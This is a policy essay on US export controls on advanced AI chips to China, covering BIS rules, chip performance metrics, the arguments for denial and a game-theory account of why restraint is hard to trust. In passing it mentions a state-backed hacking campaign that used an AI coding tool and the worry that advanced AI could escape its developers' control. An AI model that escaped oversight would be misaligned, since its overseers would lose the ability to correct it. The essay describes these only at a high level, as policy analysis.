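# Export controls on advanced AI chips to China and the argument against relying on Chinese restraint

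## What the export controls cover and how they came about

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips, which companies use to train and run systems such as chatbots and coding agents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It has also restricted the memory used in these chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, some rentals to Chinese companies of chips in data centres abroad. The rules have changed every year, and not every change has tightened them. In January 2026 BIS made it possible to export to China a class of chip that it had previously refused almost automatically.

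BIS justifies the controls on military and human-rights grounds. Some people who worry about AI safety also support them because they doubt that Chinese developers would voluntarily slow down or adopt safeguards if advanced AI required it. They therefore want an external limit on those developers' computing power. Others would rather sell China the chips or seek restraint on both sides. Much of the disagreement depends on what the chips do, who makes them and how far US law reaches.

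### The chips and their makers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training or running the model consists mostly of multiplying those numbers by other numbers and adding up the results. A general-purpose processor does a few of these calculations at a time. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mounted next to them to supply them with data. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is still the usual standard of comparison, has 80 billion transistors and 80 gigabytes of HBM.

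Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes far more than one chip. At its theoretical peak, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. A real training run might get 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 800 years to complete a run of 10^25 operations, the size above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s would finish it in about a month if the links between them were fast enough for them to work as one machine.

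Running the finished model also takes many chips. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least thirteen H100s to hold it. For each fragment of text, the chips must read the parameters in use from memory again. Memory speed can therefore matter more than arithmetic speed, which has made the export rules harder to write.

Very few companies can make any of this. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no factory, so TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. American companies also supply much of the equipment for etching, coating and inspecting chips, and most of the software used to design them. A buyer who loses access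 to one of these stages cannot easily find another supplier. China has its own line of AI chips, Huawei's Ascend series, but SMIC, which makes them, has to work without ASML's best machines because the Dutch government has never allowed their export to China.

The United States and several allies together control the supply. The United States can restrict exports by Nvidia and Micron directly, but for ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers it depends on their governments' cooperation or on the unusual reach of its own export law.

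### How the law works

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and hear comments before a rule takes effect. BIS has issued most of the chip rules as "interim final rules", which bind companies almost immediately and are open to comment afterwards. Companies complained about this after the first rule and asked for longer notice. BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts.

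BIS lists controlled goods by code on the Commerce Control List. AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The entries describe performance rather than name products, so they cover any chip that is powerful enough, whoever makes it. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the item is going, who will use it and for what. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations under special restrictions, and it can require a licence for a particular use, such as building a supercomputer.

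How far a licence requirement restricts exports depends on the policy under which BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case" review the outcome is open, and under a "presumption of approval" the applicant can expect approval. BIS can completely change the trade in a product by moving it from one policy to another without changing the list of controlled items, as it did in January 2026.

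The rules refer to countries by group. China is in Country Group D:5, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes D:5 as the countries under a US arms embargo. For export purposes, China includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in D:5, so the rules repeatedly refer to "D:5 or Macau". Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise US concerns about national security or missile technology. Groups A:5 and A:6 consist of allies and partners, which are exempt from several of the chip requirements.

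US jurisdiction ordinarily covers goods in the United States, American goods wherever they are, and foreign goods with more than a small share of American content. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Shenzhen might fall into none of these categories. BIS covers such chips through "foreign direct product" rules, which put a foreign-made item under US control if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it depends on equipment that is such a product. Nearly all designers of advanced chips use American software, and nearly all the factories use American machines, so hardly any advanced chip falls outside these rules. BIS had applied such a rule to Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it created two more, for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and extended an existing one to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

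The 2022 rule also requires a company headquartered in China to get a US licence before sending an advanced AI chip design out of China for manufacture, if it used certain American software to design the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies this requirement on the grounds that the Chinese military had used chips designed by Chinese firms.

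For many years the law had one large gap. A Chinese company could rent time on chips in a foreign data centre even if shipping it those chips would have required a licence. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

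### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reproduces the whole of entry 3A090, with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Datasheets normally include this doubling, so one can simply multiply the datasheet figure by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together. If the results differ between number formats, the highest one counts.

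Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the result by choosing a different number format. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so speed multiplied by bit length comes out about the same for both. The top threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but the figure is for calculations with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, which doesn't use the shortcut. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for the university's computing cluster, notes that the values without sparsity are half as large, or 1,979 trillion in this case. Multiplying 1,979 by the 8-bit length of the operations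 gives 15,832, about 3.3 times the threshold. The 16-bit figure gives the same result (989.5 × 16).

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the rules tightened in 2023, performs about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under half the threshold and about a seventh of the H100's.

A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, counting only circuits that use modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it in 2023 to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the top category, 3A090.a, if its density is at least 5.92, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. A middle category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a density below 5.92 that have either a TPP from 2,400 up to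 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Judging by these numbers, Nvidia seems to have designed the H20 precisely to fit within the limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400. At that TPP it needs an area of more than 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, and its area is about 814, the same as the H100's. Nvidia used a full-sized chip and limited it to a fraction of the arithmetic a chip that size could do.

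It did not cut the memory. TPP takes no account of how fast a chip can read its memory, and on that score the H20 beats the H100:

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 2,615 | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
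| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

The H20 is a poor substitute for an H100 for training a large model, but it is much better for running one than its TPP suggests. Any single measure would probably have had a gap like this, and companies have designed chips to fit whichever gap the current rule left.

### October 2022 and October 2023

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, and it took effect in stages over the following two weeks. It created the entries for AI chips and the computers containing them, and set a presumption of denial for most applications to send either to China. It also required licences for items bound for Chinese supercomputers, for certain chipmaking equipment, and for Americans to support the production of advanced chips in China, regardless of where the goods involved came from. BIS reviewed applications case by case for chipmaking factories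 in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for the controls included Chinese work on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, faster military decision-making, and the surveillance of citizens. The bureau said it no longer relied on stopping sales to military users alone because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, makes it hard for a supplier to tell what an item is for. The older controls on Americans' activities had therefore lost much of their effect, since they generally applied only when the person knew of a forbidden use.

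Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence if it passed 4,800 on an earlier version of the TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for China. They kept nearly all of the arithmetic speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so both were legal to sell.

The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, extended the controls to these chips. BIS had concluded that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as those inside. It dropped the data-exchange test, kept the 4,800 threshold, and introduced the present definitions of TPP and performance density. Chips for consumer products such as gaming computers stayed outside the entry if their TPP was below 4,800. BIS also created an exception for chips in the middle category and consumer chips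 above 4,800. Sellers could ship these to China if they notified BIS in advance and BIS did not object within 25 days.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made two further changes because of reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, which brought in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, among others. Most applications for countries outside D:5 and Macau carried a presumption of approval. It also began to base the requirement on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination, so a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence even for chips it meant to install elsewhere.

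### December 2024 to August 2025

Until then, the chip entry had covered processors. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on HBM and more types of chipmaking equipment, along with new foreign direct product rules aimed at the production of advanced chips. The memory control applies to any separately sold product that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. HBM already packaged with a processor counts as part of the processor, so the December rule matters for Chinese companies that make their own AI chips and need memory to put in them.

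The Biden administration went much further in its last week. On 15 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, whose stated purpose was to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. The rule would have required a licence to export top-category chips anywhere in the world, with easy terms for close allies, quotas for most other countries and refusal for those under arms embargoes. It would also have controlled AI models for the first time, by requiring a licence to export the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models.

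Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The formal rescission took another eighteen months, and the rule stayed in the regulations until then, which later caused confusion.

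A less famous rule from January 2025 stayed in force. It makes TSMC and other companies that manufacture or package chips for others responsible for checking what those chips are. They must presume that any advanced logic chip belongs in the top category and is meant for a data centre. They can rebut the presumption only if a designer approved or authorised by BIS vouches for the chip's performance, or if the factory or an approved packager attests that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that rises in later years for chips without HBM.

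The H20 had been legal to sell in China because it fell below every threshold. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, or any other chip with similar memory or interconnect speed, and sales stopped. BIS did this without changing the published list, since it can impose a requirement on a company by informing the company of it. It had done the same to Nvidia in August 2022, a few weeks before the first rule came out. In July 2025 the government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August BIS began to issue them. People often describe this as a ban and its reversal, which is accurate about the effect on trade, but the licence requirement remained.

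### 2026

The next change concerned much stronger chips. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X only just fits under the TPP limit, and Nvidia's B200 is well above both limits. Sellers still need a licence for the H200, which has more than three times the TPP at which the top category of control begins. But they now have a chance of getting one, because the new TPP ceiling is more than four times that threshold. BIS attached conditions, which are discussed with the argument for selling. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries, and sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad, still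 face a presumption of denial.

The next document addressed a problem that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the controls on those operations abroad. BIS had required licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China since November 2023. For top-category chips, the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into a new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older one still applied. If it didn't, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could buy the best chips without a licence.

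On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the 2025 announcement of non-enforcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The office cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the decision had little practical effect, but it made the legal position even less clear.

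On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the exporters' question by confirming in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the November 2023 licence requirement still applied. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS added that bona fide data-centre operators who were otherwise complying with the regulations could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

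The guidance covered Chinese companies that buy chips abroad, but not those that rent them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in force since 19 November, covers renting. Suppliers now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to forbidden users. US-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the seller files reports.

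The same rule finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the control on model parameters. Morrison Foerster notes that one surviving piece is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order now requires the term. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

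## The case for denying China advanced AI chips

Three weeks before BIS issued its first rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for American export policy. Until then, the government had followed a "sliding scale", under which it tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, so the chips China could buy improved as American chips did. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

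A fixed performance limit produces a growing lead as new chips improve, even if no one tightens it. Nvidia's H100 has 3.3 times the threshold TPP, and its successor, the B200, has about 7.5 times. By the same reasoning, BIS partly returned to the sliding scale in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of the H200, which is one generation behind the B200.

In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the first rule more modestly, as restricting China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips "used in military applications". Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, calls the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a small number of technologies. *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (2024), a review of the Biden administration's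 record by the Berlin think tank GPPi, concluded that his earlier phrase described the policy better. The two phrases are compatible, since one is about how many technologies to control and the other about how far to stay ahead in them. But a policy of the largest possible lead has no natural stopping point, because there is still a case for pushing Chinese developers further behind however far they fall.

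The aim still has supporters now that the administration has left office. Sullivan writes that relaxing the controls means "voluntarily surrendering" one of America's most decisive advantages. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, repeated the call for the largest possible lead when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. The Trump administration describes its aim differently. In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to promote American technology worldwide while keeping it from uses that threaten national security, but sets no target for the size of the lead.

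### From powerful AI to a limit on chips

Supporters of denial start from what they expect AI to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it will soon be the dominant source of military and economic power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) adds that AI could remove a limit on authoritarian governments, which have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression.

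The most concrete evidence so far comes from hacking. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the senators about a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's own coding tool against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The campaign is good evidence that AI helps a state's hackers, but poor evidence for chip controls in particular, because the hackers used an American model and needed no advanced chips of their own.

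If AI brings power, a country could hold a rival back by withholding something needed to build it, but most of what China needs can't be withheld. China has excellent researchers and plenty of data. By Chhabra's figures, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. New methods spread through publications and when people change jobs. Chips, however, are physical objects that very few companies can make, so governments can count them and stop shipments. Chhabra called access to chips, and to the tools for making them, the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

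Developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, but if everyone has the same methods, whoever has more chips still ends up with the better model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower reported cost. Amodei responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching any given level of ability by about a factor of four each year. DeepSeek's result was roughly what he would have expected. He also argued that companies don't keep the savings, because a more capable model is worth so much to them that they spend the same money, or more, on training a better one.

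The case for denying China chips depends on China being unable to make enough itself. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, under which Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies' output was probably a hundred times larger. He considers chipmaking machines a more durable source of leverage than chips, because a buyer can stockpile or smuggle chips but will struggle to replace a factory's full set of equipment.

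Anthropic concludes that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening the controls and stopping "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic doesn't derive this range, but other figures in its paper allow a rough check. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries know the same methods and neither adds chips, China could match today's best American model once methods become eleven times as efficient. At Amodei's rate of improvement, which is fourfold a year, that takes about 21 months. If both countries instead triple their stock of chips every year, China's effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, and the delay falls to just under 12 months.

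The tripling is only an illustration, and real developers don't share all their methods, but the range looks reasonable on these assumptions. By the same arithmetic, a constant ratio of chips gives a constant delay, so the lead grows only if the advantage compounds. Anthropic thinks it will, because more chips allow more experiments, which turn up better methods, and because AI models increasingly do the research that produces their successors.

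### The Chinese military and the few chips it needs

People who call for a lead over China in AI may want to keep chips from the Chinese military, to slow Chinese AI as a whole, or to stop any authoritarian state from developing the most powerful AI first. Supporters of the controls often treat these goals as one, but evidence for one may do little to support the others.

The military goal is the easiest to defend and probably the hardest to achieve directly, because the purchases involved are so small. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) covers procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about $1.7 million. They obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies, and the chips were often buried in large orders for many products. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued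 Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies involved in such purchases. (PLA stands for People's Liberation Army, the Chinese military.)

Nvidia draws the opposite conclusion from the small numbers. Its spokesman John Rizzo has said that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That is fair for training the largest models, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), describe a military laboratory's May 2025 request for sixteen H100s to support research using one DeepSeek model and one Alibaba model. The larger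 model has about 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100s.

Sixteen chips would therefore have been plenty for running these models, and export controls probably couldn't reliably stop a purchase that small. Amodei has conceded that he doesn't believe the controls were designed to stop China from getting even a few tens of thousands of chips.

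McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reply that the military also depends on chips bought by Chinese companies. Chinese units have asked for commercial models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and the developers trained many of these models on American chips. One request was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and another, from a unit in Anhui Province, was for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. As far as the researchers know, China's best models come from its companies, not the government. If so, a chip shortage at those companies would leave the military with worse models, no matter how many H100s it bought itself.

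The reply works, but accepting it means giving up the narrow goal of holding back only China's military. If the military gets its AI from ordinary commercial developers, holding it back requires holding back those developers, which means slowing Chinese AI as a whole. BIS had already moved in this direction in 2022, when it cited "military-civil fusion" as a reason not to rely only on controls aimed at military buyers.

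There is also some doubt about how much the military gains. Procurement notices show what units wanted, but not what they received or whether it worked, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot establish from their records how extensively the military uses American chips. Many of the notices require Chinese technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024, many of them for small sums with short deadlines. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) takes this as a sign that the military wants to find out quickly and cheaply which technologies work. He also accepts that some military applications, particularly in computer vision, don't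 necessarily need advanced chips. There is still a case for expecting a chip shortage to harm the Chinese military, but not in every application.

### Slowing China and getting there first

Supporters of denial rarely say they want to slow all Chinese AI for its own sake. In a footnote to the DeepSeek essay, Amodei says he doesn't want to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life, only to prevent military dominance. But the same chip can help design a drug or a missile, so a limit on the total number of chips affects both. Anyone who supports such a limit has to accept that it will also slow civilian progress in China.

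Amodei's main concern was who would first build AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything. In January 2025 he thought this would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", with two leading AI powers. Amodei didn't expect the two to stay in balance, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and already had a huge industrial base. If China could not get millions of chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such systems. He thought that only well-enforced export controls could prevent China from getting that many chips.

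Anthropic's *2028* presents the same choice as two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens the controls and curbs distillation. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. Democratic governments use that time to set rules for AI, and they have more leverage over Beijing. In the second scenario, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI services abroad from data centres that run on older chips. It can spare those chips because American ones meet much of the demand at home.

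American models are still slightly better in the bad scenario, but China gains its advantage through quick adoption and low prices, which chip controls affect only indirectly. The scenarios also leave out two outcomes that would complicate the argument: China staying close despite strict controls, and the United States staying well ahead after selling some chips. Anthropic considers the first unlikely, mainly because better methods multiply the value of chips but cannot replace them. The scenarios illustrate this view but don't add evidence for it.

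Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells access to its models and competes with Chinese developers that offer cheaper ones. Controls that leave those developers short of chips weaken them as competitors, as would the action Anthropic wants against distillation. Anthropic also needs advanced chips, and would face more competition for them if Chinese companies could buy them freely. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), who favour controls, write in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the restrictions have raised the value of American and allied firms "by constraining their strongest competitors".

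Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had put national security ahead of near-term profit. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies worldwide whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted countries, which presumably cost it some sales. He also asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would stop rivals from picking up the customers Anthropic had turned away. Anthropic's commercial stake doesn't make its argument wrong, and Sullivan reached a similar position while in government. But that stake is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain when Anthropic estimates how much the controls achieve.

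### What a delay of a year or two would achieve

Denying China advanced chips might keep it only a year or two behind, but even a temporary lead is worth having for military purposes. While China's models are worse, its targeting software and cyber tools are worse too. Bresnick calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time", and he wants American forces to use that time to adopt AI and protect themselves against Chinese surveillance. The delay achieves much less if they don't use it this way.

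A steady delay would also keep Chinese AI as a whole behind, but the economic effect could be small. Anthropic accepts that a country with worse models could still gain the advantage by using them sooner and more widely. Chhabra noted that China's manufacturing and defence base is more than twice the size of America's, which could make China better able to exploit powerful AI once it has the technology.

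A one-year lead is enough for the United States to get powerful AI first, but it doesn't keep China from getting it second, and some of the fears behind the goal of being first are about China having it at all. Amodei worries that powerful AI could make autocratic repression permanent. If the Chinese government gets such systems in 2029 instead of 2028, its citizens are safe from that for one more year. To protect them for good, the gap would have to be permanent, or the United States would have to use its temporary lead to obtain lasting limits on what Beijing does.

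Sullivan's argument doesn't require a permanent lead, because he doesn't expect a decisive moment. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, he said governments had to plan for the "distinct possibility" of transformative AI within a couple of years, but he foresaw no end state in which one side simply wins. On that view, a lead is useful for as long as a country keeps renewing it. Amodei's argument requires a more lasting lead. He hopes AI systems will help build better ones and so make a temporary lead durable, though he says only that this is possible.

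Whether it happens depends partly on how easily others can copy a breakthrough. Sullivan and Feldman sort possible futures by that question, by whether AI progress leads to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans and can improve itself) and by whether China is racing for the lead. If China is racing, they judge chip controls as follows:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
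| Progress leads to superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as anyone can enforce them | Useless if China has its own good chips; otherwise a way to buy time |
| Progress levels off for a long period | Useful for slowing China, if they don't hinder American sales elsewhere | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |

Critics of the controls have mostly attacked the assumption about superintelligence. In February, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that progress from larger models had stalled and that the case for the strictest controls had therefore collapsed. A new model undercut that argument in April, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security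 bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Rapid progress makes a lead more valuable but no harder to copy. Anthropic itself estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, but describes Chinese developers as "not far behind" after more than three years of controls. It blames distillation and Chinese access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. If the United States could close off those routes, the top left-hand corner of the table might be the right description. Otherwise the top right-hand corner is closer, and the controls mainly delay Chinese developers.

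Sullivan and Feldman write that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it would still have to choose whether to try to stop others from getting there. Amodei's unipolar world could last only if the United States did so, or if its systems improved so quickly that nobody could catch up. Export controls can help create the opportunity for a lasting lead, but a government that supports them for this reason still has to decide what it would do with a year or two alone in front.

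## The argument against relying on Chinese restraint

One thing a country could do with a year or two in front is slow down. The arguments so far would apply to any technology that brings military power, but many AI researchers also think that advanced AI could escape its developers' control, and they want time to learn how to prevent that. A country that takes the time gives its rivals a chance to catch up. This worry leads to a separate argument for the controls:

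1. Advanced AI may become so dangerous that its developers ought to slow down, or adopt safeguards that have the same effect.
2. If American developers do this and Chinese developers don't, China may take the lead, which would also be dangerous.
3. American developers should therefore slow down by more than their lead only if they have good reason to expect Chinese developers to hold back too.
4. A promise that nobody outside China can check isn't a good enough reason.
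5. The United States and its allies can limit China's supply of chips without China's agreement.
6. A shortage of chips slows Chinese developers and so gives American developers more time.

The conclusion is that the United States should limit China's chips and shouldn't count on Chinese developers to hold back by choice.

The second half of that conclusion follows from the first four premises. The first half also requires the last two, and it requires that the controls not undermine a better option, such as an agreement that each side could verify. The argument gives no reason to reject such an agreement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

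### Two reasons to doubt a promise

People give two reasons for the fourth premise and often don't distinguish them. In the strong form of the argument, Chinese developers would break a promise to hold back. In the weak form, outsiders couldn't tell whether the developers had kept the promise, so they can't rely on it much even if the developers mean it.

The strong form of the argument is a forecast about intentions and needs evidence about China in particular, while the weak form needs only evidence about what outsiders can see and would apply to any country. Good enough inspections would solve the problem the weak form describes. If the strong form is right, inspections help only when the prospect of being caught is enough to change China's behaviour.

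Amodei's own view is somewhere between the two. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, the interviewer cited Xi Jinping's decision to take climate change seriously as a hopeful precedent. Amodei replied that, as he understood it, China had a mixed record of keeping its climate commitments, and that he would expect something similar with AI. He said a treaty might make things 10 per cent safer, and "we should absolutely seize that 10%". He also understood that Chinese officials had shown little interest when the US government sent a delegation to talk about AI safety.

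That gives the strong form little support, because most governments have a mixed record and China has made no promise to slow down AI that anyone could test. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw "little sign" in June of any AI arms control agreement between the two countries. The fourth premise needs only the weak form, which is much easier to defend.

A promise from a company poses a further difficulty. Suppose DeepSeek's managers publicly agreed not to train models above a certain size. Their promise wouldn't cover Alibaba or an army laboratory. The Chinese government could also order DeepSeek to train larger models anyway, or to pass its models and methods to somebody else, and the managers couldn't appeal to an independent court. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Anthropic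 stresses that Chinese AI developers operate under Beijing's jurisdiction.

A promise from the Chinese government would be worth more than one from a company, because Beijing can give orders to every Chinese developer at once, probably more easily than Washington can to American ones. This difference between companies and the state is a good reason to negotiate with the government instead of the companies, but it doesn't show that nobody in China could make a binding promise.

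### Two games

Game theory helps to show how much of the argument depends on distrust. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, uses it to explain to newcomers why one country can't solve the problem by slowing down alone. In the simplest version, the United States and China each choose between holding back and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers here are invented, with higher ones better and the American result first:

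| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and exchanging promises doesn't help, because a side that has promised to hold back still does better by racing.

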